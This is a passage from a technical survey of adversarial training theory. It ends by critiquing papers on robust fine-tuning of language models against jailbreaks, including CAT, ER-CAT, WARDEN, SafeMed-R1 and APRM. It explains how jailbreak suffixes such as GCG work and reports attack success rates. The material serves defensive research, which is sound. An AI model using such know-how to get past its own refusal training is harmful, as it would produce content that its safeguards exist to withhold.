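All of these theorems also assume strong concavity in δ, so the controlled comparisons of GDA with multi-step ascent use the penalized objective.

### GDA against multi-step ascent

Boţ and Böhm first compare the methods on a small problem,

    f(θ, δ) = −θ²/4 + θδ − δ²/2

with Φ(θ) = θ²/4. They set both step sizes to 0.5 and give the multi-step method ten ascent steps per descent step. Alternating GDA beats both simultaneous GDA and multi-step ascent. Because the updates are linear, we can calculate the long-run rates directly. The last column counts gradients in θ and δ separately.

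| Method | Factor per round | Rounds to shrink the error 1,000 times | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 0.935 | 103 | 207 |
| Alternating GDA | 0.791 | 29 | 59 |
| Ten ascent steps | 0.750 | 24 | 264 |

Ten ascent steps solve the inner problem almost exactly but save only five rounds over alternating GDA. Boţ and Böhm also searched over a grid of step sizes, and alternating GDA consistently needed the fewest gradient computations. However, the problem is unusually easy, with a condition number of about 1.8. For very small steps, any ratio ρ above ½ gives convergence, whereas under the theorem of Lin and colleagues the ratio would be about 124.

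Lin and colleagues compared the two methods by training convolutional ELU networks with the penalized objective on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10, using penalty weights of 0.4 and 1.3. Their GDA runs used a descent step of 5×10⁻⁵ and an ascent step of 10⁻³. The multi-step runs used 10⁻³ for both and took 20 ascent steps before each descent step. Over 20 ascent steps, the total step length for θ is therefore about the same in both methods, but GDA spreads it over 20 smaller updates.

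GDA had higher test accuracy for the same training time on all three datasets, with the largest gain on CIFAR10. However, the step-size ratio was only 20. The proof uses a ratio of 16(κ + 1)², which is at least 64 because κ cannot be below 1, so the theorem does not cover these runs for any κ. If we drop the constants and require only ρ = κ², a ratio of 20 corresponds to κ ≈ 4.5, but Lin and colleagues do not report κ for their networks. The example of Li, Farnia and colleagues shows that a ratio of 20 can fail once κ reaches 20. The runs suggest that training can work with a much smaller ratio than the theorem requires, but they do not test the theorem's rate.

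The experiments by Lin and colleagues are also a weak test of accurate inner maximization. The penalty with γ = 0.4 contributes a downward curvature of 0.8. If the loss adds no curvature, a gradient step of 10⁻³ removes 0.08% of the distance to the maximizer, and 20 steps remove 1.6%. With γ = 1.3, 20 steps remove about 5%. The 20-step attacks were therefore far from solving the inner problem, unless the losses curved downward much more steeply or the multi-step runs carried their perturbations over. Lin and colleagues do not say whether they attacked the test images, so their accuracy curves may not measure robustness.

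Boţ and Böhm do report accuracy on adversarial examples for the same three datasets, averaged over five random seeds. Alternating GDA consistently beat simultaneous GDA with no extra computation. A multi-step method with about 15 ascent steps did slightly better than alternating GDA but took about eight times as long. This is consistent with the result of Lin and colleagues, who compared the methods at equal training times. A faster method can be ahead at every such time and still end up slightly behind once the slower method finishes its run.

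Alternation helped more here than the proofs suggest, possibly because of how long perturbations are stored. Boţ and Böhm note that alternating GDA uses each new perturbation immediately, while simultaneous GDA stores it until the next full pass through the training images. By then the network has changed hundreds of times. In the theorems, every perturbation moves in every round, so this delay does not occur. The benefit also depends on taking the ascent step first at each visit to an image. If the descent step came first, as in the algorithm that Boţ and Böhm analyse, alternating GDA would also use a perturbation from the previous pass.

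### Free training at a fixed budget

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) varied the number m of consecutive passes through each batch. To keep training time roughly constant, it used fewer epochs for larger m, and all the runs below took between 767 and 816 minutes. The table gives accuracy in percent, and PGD-20 is a PGD attack with 20 steps.

| m | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
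|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 69.20 | 15.37 |
| 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 65.28 | 20.64 |
| 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 62.13 | 25.88 |
| 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 59.27 | 25.15 |

Every row uses about the same number of network updates and ascent steps, but a larger m keeps each perturbation on its own images for longer. The share of network updates that use perturbations left over from other images falls from half at m = 2 to one in eight at m = 8, and accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 rises by almost 13 points. This fits the central idea of the GDA proofs, that δ has to stay close to the maximizer for the θ-gradient to be useful. Accuracy under attack stops improving by m = 10, while clean accuracy keeps falling. The paper had warned that repeating a batch too often could make the network generalize worse.

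*SORA* (2026) still uses free training as a baseline, with m = 8 and ten epochs, alongside the single-step method, which requires even less compute.

### Single-step training and its sudden failures

Single-step training uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by r in the direction that raises the loss. Each batch then needs two gradient computations instead of the eight in seven-step PGD training. The method often works for a while and then collapses, a failure known as *catastrophic overfitting*. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports an experiment in which the FGSM-trained network ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for a network trained with ten PGD steps.

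A single step relies on the slope at its starting point and ignores everything between there and the limit. Take one pixel with r = 1 and the loss

    f(δ) = exp(2 sin πδ)

The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 1, the same as on the clean image. The maximum is 7.4, at δ = 0.5. A network whose loss takes this shape looks robust during training but fails against an attack with smaller steps. The convergence bound for very wide networks in the previous section allows this outcome, because it limits the loss only under the attack used in training.

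Even if the loss were strongly concave in δ, a step of fixed length could overshoot the maximum. On δ − δ², FGSM also lands at δ = 1, where the loss is no higher than at the start. An ordinary gradient step of size 1/ℓ = ½ lands on the maximum.

A random starting perturbation helps, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* finds that it does not prevent the collapse at larger radii. The paper attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate. If an attack starts at a uniformly random point and takes a step of size r, about half the pixels reach their limits, and the others stop at random points between zero and the limit. The typical Euclidean length is then √(2/3), or 82%, of the length without a random start. In CIFAR10 experiments in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022),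 the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested whether the random start is needed. Single-step training with a random start failed after about 15,000 batches. A second run had no random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever it collapsed. It collapsed several times, but those few batches were enough for it to recover each time, and it reached robust accuracy.

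Another remedy brings single-step training closer to the algorithm in the proofs. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes FGSM-MEP, which uses information from previous epochs to choose the starting perturbations. As in GDA, a single ascent step then has less distance to cover because it builds on earlier steps. The method's success suggests that much of the trouble with single-step training comes from starting afresh each time. However, the method still takes sign steps, and the GDA theorems do not prove that it converges.

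### Increasing the accuracy of the attack during training

Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10 with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards. It was more robust than a network trained with PGD from the start, and late in training, the attacks used to train it came closer to solving the inner problem, as measured by FOSC. This suggests that a stronger attack is not always better early in training, even though the error floors in the theorems fall as the attack becomes more accurate.

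Their full method, Dynamic, gradually tightens the required FOSC value. They compared it with standard PGD training and with Curriculum, an earlier method that increases the number of ascent steps over time. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR10 with r = 8/255. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the WideResNet is much larger than the eight-layer network.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
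|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | Standard | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight layers | Curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight layers | Dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| WideResNet | Standard | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training raises accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.4 points on the small network and 2.9 on the large one. Under C&W, the gains shrink to 0.9 and 0.5 points, and the tables don't report variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Increasing only the number of ascent steps, from 10 to 40 at size r/6, barely changed robustness. Twelve such steps can move any pixel across its whole allowed range, so most of the extra steps could add little.

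These results date from 2019, and robust accuracy has risen since. In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report robust accuracy between 50.80% and 62.76% on CIFAR10 for a WideResNet trained with eight different set-ups. They used AutoAttack, a collection of four attacks that is a harder test than PGD-20 alone. The top figure is not a record for the field.

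### Robust overfitting

Longer adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack falls on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, under both per-pixel and Euclidean limits on the perturbation. If every stationary point of Φ were a robust classifier, as Lin and colleagues remark, longer training should at least do no harm.

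They also found that stopping early helped as much as almost all recent changes to the training algorithm. None of the other remedies they tried, including regularization and data augmentation, did significantly better than early stopping when used alone. This matters for results such as Dynamic's two-point gain, because Wang and colleagues did not compare their schedule with standard training stopped early.

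Xiao and colleagues derive their bound on robust overfitting from *uniform stability*, which measures how much the trained network's loss can change when one training image is replaced. If this change is small, so is the expected gap between training and test loss. To bound the change, they compare two training runs that make the same random choices but use datasets differing in one image. Suppose the loss is convex in θ with slope at most G, and let L again bound how fast the θ-gradient changes with δ.

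- If both runs draw the same image, the kinks in Φ can push the two networks apart by at most 2Lrη_θ.
- If they draw the image that differs, which happens with probability 1/n, the distance grows by at most 2Gη_θ.

After T steps, with S = Tη_θ, the expected distance between the two networks is at most S(2Lr + 2G/n). Multiplying by G bounds the gap between training and test loss. Longer training raises this gap but reduces the optimization error, which is about R²/S for a run that starts at distance R from the best θ. Apart from a small term that depends only on the step size, the test loss therefore exceeds its best possible value by at most

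    2GLrS + 2G²S/n + R²/S

Only the first term is specific to adversarial training. For example, with G = 1, R = 10, n = 50,000 and r = 0, the bound is smallest at S ≈ 1,580, where it equals 0.13. If 2Lr = 0.01 instead, the bound is smallest at S ≈ 100, which means stopping about 16 times earlier, and its minimum rises to 2.0.

Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a fixed learning rate with radii r between 2 and 10, and robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. This matches the bound only qualitatively, because network losses are not convex in θ and nobody has measured the constants. A version of the bound for nonconvex losses has a similar interpretation, but it requires step sizes that shrink during training.

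The 2024 method of Xiao and colleagues adds a penalty (p/2)‖θ − u‖² to the training loss and slowly moves the anchor u towards θ, much as Smoothed-AGDA does. For weakly convex losses, and without assuming strong concavity, they prove a stability bound that shrinks with n and has no separate term in r, provided that training solves each penalized problem accurately enough. In their experiments, robust test accuracy no longer fell late in training. The next table shows accuracy in percent under AutoAttack. TRADES is a loss that adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the network's predictions, and the extra data are unlabelled images.

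| Training | Adversarial loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 50.80 | 51.91 |
| With the anchor | 51.66 | 55.23 |
| With extra data | 58.41 | 59.45 |
| With both | 59.14 | 62.76 |

The anchor adds 0.9 points with the adversarial loss and 3.3 with TRADES. Averaging the weights during training, a common technique without a comparable proof, performs about as well as the anchor. The extra data add the most, more than 7 points with either loss, but they change the training set, which the convergence theorems treat as fixed.

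## How robust fine-tuning papers use the convergence theorems

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a task or change its behaviour. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its *embedding*. These embeddings can take the place of pixels in the adversarial objective:

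    minimize over θ:   average over prompts x of  [ max over ‖δ_j‖ ≤ r of  L(θ, E(x) + δ, y) ]

Here E(x) holds the embeddings of the prompt, δ_j is the perturbation of the j-th token, and y is the desired answer.

Other versions differ in what the adversary controls. Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary change the weight of each training example as well as its embeddings. The adversary can also be a second language model that writes misleading text for a *reward model*, a network that scores the output of other models.

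FreeLB and SMART, both from 2019, perturbed embeddings while fine-tuning models such as BERT. FreeLB averaged the θ-gradients over several ascent steps, while SMART penalized the largest change in the model's output that a small perturbation could cause. Both aimed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary test sets, whereas much of the recent work is about *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse.

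### Why text falls outside the gradient theory

The convergence proofs for gradient descent-ascent require small steps and a convex set, so they do not cover attacks that search over tokens. A typical jailbreak appends a string of tokens to a harmful request, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Gradient ascent cannot search these strings directly, because a small step away from one token does not lead to another. The set of allowed prompts is also not convex, since the average of two embeddings is usually not the embedding of any token.

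Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Sophie Xhonneux and co-authors introduced for language models in 2024, therefore runs PGD on the embeddings. This restores the gradient and the convex set but changes which attacks the adversary can make. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 0 and 1, and the perturbation radius is r = 0.05. The adversary can move the first token's embedding to 0.03, which no user can type, but it cannot replace the first token with the second. So the worst-case loss over embeddings is not an upper bound on the loss over actual prompts.

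The objective itself is also not quite a min-max problem. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the part for harmful prompts as

    minimize over θ:   log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ*) − log p(safe answer | E(x) + δ*)

    where δ* maximizes  log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ)  over ‖δ_j‖ ≤ r

Another term in the training loss keeps the model useful on ordinary prompts. The adversary maximizes only the first of the two logarithms, so δ* need not maximize the loss that training minimizes. As with the ten weighted attacks on MNIST, Danskin's theorem then does not remove the gradient term for how δ* changes with θ, even if PGD solves the adversary's problem exactly.

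### SafeMed-R1 and convergence by citation

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model that answers questions about medical images, using the usual min-max objective in two stages. In the first stage, the adversary raises the model's loss on the correct answer. In the second, the adversary lowers the expected reward from a reward model, and the model learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average.

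The convergence analysis in an appendix assumes that the ordinary loss and the expected reward are smooth in θ, and that gradients and rewards are bounded. It assumes nothing about the shape of the loss in δ. For ordinary fine-tuning, the appendix states that the smallest expected squared gradient norm shrinks like 1/√T, which is a claim about stationary points. For adversarial fine-tuning, it states that training converges to a robust local minimum.

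The stronger conclusion comes without a proof. The supporting text says that PGD finds a local maximum in δ, that Danskin's theorem then gives the gradient, and that Mądry and colleagues established the rest. But Mądry and colleagues themselves relied on experiments, and Danskin's theorem needs a global maximizer. The difference matters even in a small example. Suppose the loss has two separate peaks in δ, with heights

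    1 + (θ − 1)²    and    2 + (θ + 1)²

If PGD always climbs the first peak, training converges to θ = 1, where the loss at that peak is 1. The loss at the second peak is 6 there, and the gradient of the worst-case loss Φ is 4, so θ = 1 is not a stationary point of Φ. The minimum of Φ is about 2.56, at θ = −0.25.

According to the appendix, the worst-case expected reward rises with every update in the reinforcement stage. The argument starts from an inequality for trust-region methods that guarantees improvement when the new policy stays close to the old one. GRPO replaces the explicit limit on policy changes with clipping, which removes the incentive for large changes but does not prevent them.

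Even with a strict limit, the inequality compares two policies on the same images, but in adversarial training the worst perturbation can change after the update. In the counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' corollary, a step that lowered the loss at one perturbation raised it at another. Similarly, a step that raises a reward at one perturbation can lower it at another.

The training runs also differ from the stated objective. The supervised stage alternates clean and adversarial batches. The reinforcement stage weights the adversarial reward by 0.3 and penalizes differences between the clean and adversarial outputs. The perturbations apply to the image in the main text but to the input embeddings in the appendix on experiments. The attack takes five sign steps of size 0.002 with r = 0.01, so if it starts at zero, it reaches the limit only when all five steps have the same sign.

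The measured effect is still large. Pramana and colleagues drew about 89,000 image-question pairs from OmniMedVQA, which covers eight kinds of medical imaging, and held out a fifth for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent for the model Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Fine-tuning | Answer format | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not fine-tuned | 78.00 | 59.50 |
| Ordinary | Direct | 95.43 | 26.07 |
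| Ordinary | With reasoning | 94.25 | 25.14 |
| Adversarial | Direct | 92.77 | 82.27 |
| Adversarial | With reasoning | 91.47 | 84.45 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial fine-tuning lowers scores on clean images by about 3 points and raises scores under attack by 56 to 59. The gain under attack is smaller relative to the model before any fine-tuning, at 23 to 25 points, because ordinary fine-tuning made the model much more fragile. Pramana and colleagues do not give the radius of the test attack, and they tested only PGD on the image. The results therefore show resistance to the kind of attack used in training, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

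SafeMed-R1 also describes *randomized smoothing*, a method with a real guarantee that does not depend on how training went. The model answers many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise, and the most frequent answer wins. If that answer has probability at least p > ½, no perturbation shorter than

    σ × (inverse of the normal distribution function at p)

can change it, where σ is the noise level. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. Pramana and colleagues report no certified radii for their model, and they call the evaluation computationally expensive for large models.

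### Strong concavity over policies

A *process reward model* labels each step of a solution correct or incorrect. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one against a generator, a second language model whose task is to rewrite correct steps into wrong ones. Their method, APRM, gives the reward model +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets +1 when the reward model labels a wrong step correct, 0 when it labels a wrong step incorrect, and −1 when the rewritten step is still correct.

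These rewards do not add up to zero, so the players are not minimizing and maximizing the same function, and there is no worst-case loss Φ. The goal is instead a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each player maximizes

    expected reward − τ KL(π ‖ π₀) + c H(π)

where π is the player's *policy*, the probability it gives to each possible output, and π₀ is the policy it started with. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and the entropy H is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. Both coefficients are 0.01 in the experiments.

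These terms create strong concavity because a player's expected reward is linear in its own policy, and the two terms add downward curvature of at least τ + c = 0.02. As in the work of Sinha and colleagues, the concavity comes from a penalty added to the adversary's problem, but the variable is now a probability distribution over text.

Juneja and colleagues then argue that the whole game is *strongly monotone*. Let z hold both policies and let F(z) hold both players' gradients with the sign reversed. Strong monotonicity means that, for some μ > 0 and all z and z′,

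    (F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ μ ‖z − z′‖²

When one player's gain is the other's loss, strong concavity for each player implies this condition because the interaction terms cancel. With other rewards they need not cancel, and here they don't. Let the generator choose a wrong step with probability p and the original correct step otherwise. Let the reward model accept the wrong step with probability q and always accept the correct one. The expected rewards are

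    generator:       pq − (1 − p)
    reward model:    p(1 − 2q) + (1 − p)

Suppose p rises by a small amount s and q falls by s. The expected rewards contribute s² − 2s² = −s² to the left side of the condition. Near p = q = ½, the two penalties add 0.16s², so the left side is about −0.84s², and the game is not monotone. The players would still converge in this small example, because a wrong step always gives the generator a higher reward than a correct one. The example therefore refutes the argument for convergence but does not show that training diverges.

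The theorem concerns *optimistic* gradient updates, which extrapolate from the previous gradient:

    z_{t+1} = z_t − η [ 2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}) ]

For a μ-strongly monotone, L-Lipschitz F, these updates converge geometrically if η is small enough. This result is established, and the appendix mostly cites earlier work for it. However, the appendix also gives the limit η ≤ μ/L², which is too high. For F(z) = z, μ = L = 1, so the limit allows η = 1. But starting from z₋₁ = z₀ = 1, the updates give 0, 1, −1, 2, −3 and diverge.

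The condition on L is also a problem because the gradient of the entropy contains the logarithm of each probability, and the logarithm's slope grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. No finite L holds for all policies, so the theorem would need policies whose probabilities all stay above some positive bound.

A larger gap is that the objective is concave over policies, but training changes the weights of two networks with eight billion parameters each, and concavity does not carry over to the weights. For example, suppose a policy has one weight w and chooses the first of two outputs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The entropy is concave in that probability, but its second derivative in w is about +0.08 at w = 3, so it is not concave in w. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the weight space is typically nonconvex, and they say they do not claim to have found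 the equilibrium. In their introduction, however, they refer to provable linear convergence to one.

The training procedure also differs from the one the theorem covers. The theorem assumes that both players update simultaneously, but in training one player takes five gradient steps while the other stays fixed, and then they switch. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, while training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method with clipped updates and random batches. Training also reuses wrong steps from older versions of the generator to keep the reward model accurate on them.

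Juneja and colleagues measured how well the reward model guides other language models on five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points across four solvers over ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier reward model. The printed averages are unreliable. For the solver Gemma-3-27B, the two reward models' averages differ by 12.6 points, which no weighting of the benchmarks can produce because the largest difference on any single benchmark is 6.4. Simple averages of the individual scores give a gain of about 2.3 points across the four solvers.

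An ablation with the solver GPT-OSS-20B supports the choice of training method. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.9% without the entropy term, to 79.2% without optimistic updates, and to 78.4% without both. But all these numbers measure problem solving. They don't measure how well the finished reward model performs against a new generator that searches for its mistakes, which would be the closest analogue of accuracy under attack.

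The remaining errors also suggest that the generator did not cover some types of error. In one case, the reward model accepted a proof that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs do not alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator has difficulty producing errors of this type.

### A robustness bound for a linear model

Fu and Wang explain why training on perturbed embeddings protects a model against jailbreaks made of ordinary tokens. Their explanation uses the theory of *in-context learning*, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and does not need strong concavity.

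In the model problem, each prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a linear rule yᵢ = w·xᵢ and a new input whose label the model must predict. The rule w changes from prompt to prompt. The model is a single layer of linear attention, with a trainable matrix W that turns each input into an embedding. During training, the adversary perturbs the embedding of every example by at most r. At test time, it perturbs the last M inputs themselves, each by at most r′.

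The inner maximum has no convenient formula, so Fu and Wang replace it with an upper bound in closed form. They minimize this surrogate with gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, and give an expression for the resulting model. For that model, they prove

    error under attack  ≤  O( (1 + M r′²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + r⁴) ) + O(1)

where σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches its inputs in different directions. For a fixed W, a larger training radius r lowers the first term. Fu and Wang conclude that perturbing embeddings provably protects against attacks on the inputs.

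The one-dimensional case shows how the protection arises. With W = 1, inputs of variance 1 and very many examples, the trained model predicts

    (correct value) / (1 + r²)

At r = 1 the model predicts half the correct value, and at r = 3 it predicts a tenth. A larger radius makes the model less sensitive to its examples, tampered with or not. In the limit it predicts zero for everything, and no attack can change that prediction. The O(1) term allows this error, so the bound alone does not show that a robust model is also accurate.

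The matrix W is also trained, which complicates the conclusion. If all its singular values double when r doubles, the first term of the bound does not change. Enlarging W can even lower the surrogate loss. In one dimension, multiplying W by 10 and dividing the attention weight by 100 leaves every prediction the same but cuts the perturbation term by a factor of 100. The surrogate therefore has no finite minimizer in that case, and the formula for the trained model is best read as giving the optimal attention weights for a given W. Takeru Miyato and co-authors anticipated this problem in 2016, when they normalized word embeddings so that a text classifier could not make the perturbations irrelevant by enlarging the embeddings.

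Based on the bound, Fu and Wang propose ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. They tested it with six attacks that operate on text, so the experiments address the gap between embeddings and tokens, which the theory covers only for the linear model. The attacks used 100 harmful requests, with five attempts for each jailbreak prompt. The next table gives the success rate of GCG and a win rate, both in percent. GCG searches for harmful suffixes token by token. For the win rate, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model.

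| Model | GCG: original | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.86 | 36.66 | 65.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 90.96 | 15.76 | 29.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.70 | 67.51 | 65.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 85.99 | 45.71 | 29.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.14 | 77.07 | 74.06 |
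| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 63.96 | 41.75 | 40.37 |

CAT clearly makes these models harder to jailbreak, but it also makes several of them much less useful. The evidence for the new penalty is weaker. ER-CAT recovers much of the win rate on Vicuna but loses another 16 points on Llama-3.1. Besides adding the penalty, ER-CAT lowers the weight on the adversarial loss from plain CAT's 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself explain a higher win rate. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1, they found no consistent effect.

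### Reweighting the training examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues keep the embedding attack and give the adversary another choice. In their method, WARDEN, the adversary may also shift weight towards the training examples with the highest loss. Let P put equal weight on all n examples, let Q be the adversary's distribution, and let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i after the embedding attack. WARDEN minimizes

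    max over Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ τ of  [ Σᵢ Qᵢ Lᵢ(θ) − γ KL(Q ‖ P) ]

where τ is now the budget for reweighting and γ is the penalty weight. The main theorem proves that this maximum equals

    min over λ ≥ 0 of  [ λτ + (λ + γ) log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp( Lᵢ(θ) / (λ + γ) ) ) ]

The proof uses convex duality, as in the Wasserstein problem of Sinha and colleagues, but optimizes over weights on examples instead of a transport plan. For a given λ, the best weights are proportional to exp(Lᵢ/(λ + γ)), where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the harder example gets 55% of the weight when λ + γ = 10 and 88% when λ + γ = 1.

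The penalty makes this part of the adversary's problem strongly concave. If the embedding perturbations were fixed and each Lᵢ were ℓ-smooth with slope at most G, the argument for penalized adversaries would give a worst-case loss with smoothness constant at most

    ℓ + G²/γ

Ordinary gradient descent with exact weights would then find an ε-stationary point in O(ε⁻²) steps. Zhang and colleagues do not claim this, and their theorem concerns only the value of the maximum for a fixed θ. In the actual method, the embedding perturbations also change with θ, and the penalty on Q does not add concavity in those perturbations.

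WARDEN computes the weights within each batch rather than over the whole training set, so the adversary cannot shift weight from an easy batch to a hard one. With one example per batch, the formula reduces to that example's loss, with no reweighting. The duality theorem still holds for each batch, but averaging the batches' worst-case values does not give the worst case over all n examples.

Zhang and colleagues added the reweighting to several methods, including CAPO, a form of robust preference optimization. CAPO trains the model to prefer a desired answer over an undesired one when the prompt's embeddings are perturbed, and measures this preference relative to the original model's. The tests used 40 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The table shows the average attack success rate and the score on 40 harmless queries, both in percent.

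| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.12 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO with WARDEN, λ optimized | 20.63 | 95 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.62 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO with WARDEN, λ optimized | 12.13 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.25 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, λ optimized | 4.50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, λ learned | 0.00 | 65 |

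The Mistral result is the strongest because attack success fell by more than half with little loss elsewhere. On Zephyr, much of the gain may come from the model also failing on harmless requests. With 40 requests, one changed outcome moves the direct-request success rate by 2.5 points, so the small differences on Llama-3 are uncertain.

How λ is set affects robustness more than the duality theorem would suggest. On Mistral, a fixed λ of 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting. Learning λ from that starting value lowered the rate to 36.9%, and solving for it at every step lowered it to about 20.6%. For any fixed λ, the formula is still an upper bound on the worst reweighted loss, so all three versions have some theoretical justification, but the theorem doesn't predict which one trains the most robust model.

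### What the theorems cover

The next table compares the four papers. The step-size ratio for SafeMed-R1 is nominal because it is the size of a sign step divided by the learning rate of AdamW, a variant of Adam.

| Paper | What the adversary controls | Source of strong concavity | Step-size ratio ρ | Optimizer for θ | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMed-R1, Pramana and colleagues | Image, or input embeddings | None | 100, then 200 in the second stage | AdamW | Nothing proved for the adversarial stages |
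| APRM, Juneja and colleagues | Text of a reasoning step | KL and entropy terms, over policies | 1 | PPO with optimistic updates | Distance to the equilibrium, if the game is strongly monotone |
| CAT analysis, Fu and Wang | Embeddings | None; a closed-form bound replaces the maximum | None | Gradient flow in the theory, AdamW in the experiments | Prediction error of a linear model under attack |
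| WARDEN, Zhang and colleagues | Weights of examples, and embeddings | KL penalty, over the weights only | None for the weights, which have a formula | Same as the base method | Worst-case reweighted loss for a fixed θ |

None of these papers proves that its training run reaches a stationary point of a worst-case loss, and none assumes that the problem is nonconvex in θ and strongly concave in δ. SafeMed-R1, APRM and WARDEN do not cite Lin and colleagues. Their theory comes from Mądry and colleagues, work on games, and convex duality.

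Theorem and computation match most closely in WARDEN, where the duality formula applies to each batch exactly as the method uses it. But the theorem concerns the adversary's weights, and the convergence of θ remains an empirical matter. APRM and the analysis of CAT both prove or cite results for a simplified version of the algorithm. Fu and Wang at least state the simplifications in their linear model explicitly, while APRM's convergence theorem assumes a property that its own rewards violate. SafeMed-R1 cites Mądry and colleagues for a result that the cited work does not contain.

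The theory's required step-size ratio does little to constrain practice here. Under strong concavity in δ, GDA can fail unless the step-size ratio ρ exceeds κ. SafeMed-R1 assumes no strong-concavity constant μ, so it has no finite κ to compare with its nominal ratio of 100. APRM's equal step sizes would be acceptable in a strongly monotone game, but the NC-SC theorems don't support them.

Each weaker use has a reasonable defense. Fu and Wang argue that looking up a token's embedding is a linear operation in real language models too, and that earlier experiments found similar behaviour in linear and ordinary attention. A solvable model can reveal a mechanism that would be hard to see in experiments on large networks, and they use six language models to test their model's main prediction, that training on embeddings helps against attacks on text. For APRM, the theory guided the design by suggesting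 regularization and optimistic updates, and removing either one lowered accuracy.

The best case for SafeMed-R1 rests on the online-learning argument for wide networks, not on the paper's own theorem. Fine-tuning starts from a capable model and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train only a small set of added weights, about 1% of the total. If the weights move so little that the loss stays nearly convex in θ, the online-learning argument applies, and it needs no concavity in δ. It would bound the average loss under the attack used in training, which is close to what the 84% accuracy measures. Pramana and colleagues do not make this argument or test its premise. LoRA also represents each weight change as a product of two trained matrices, so even a network that is linear in its original weights would not be linear in the trained ones.
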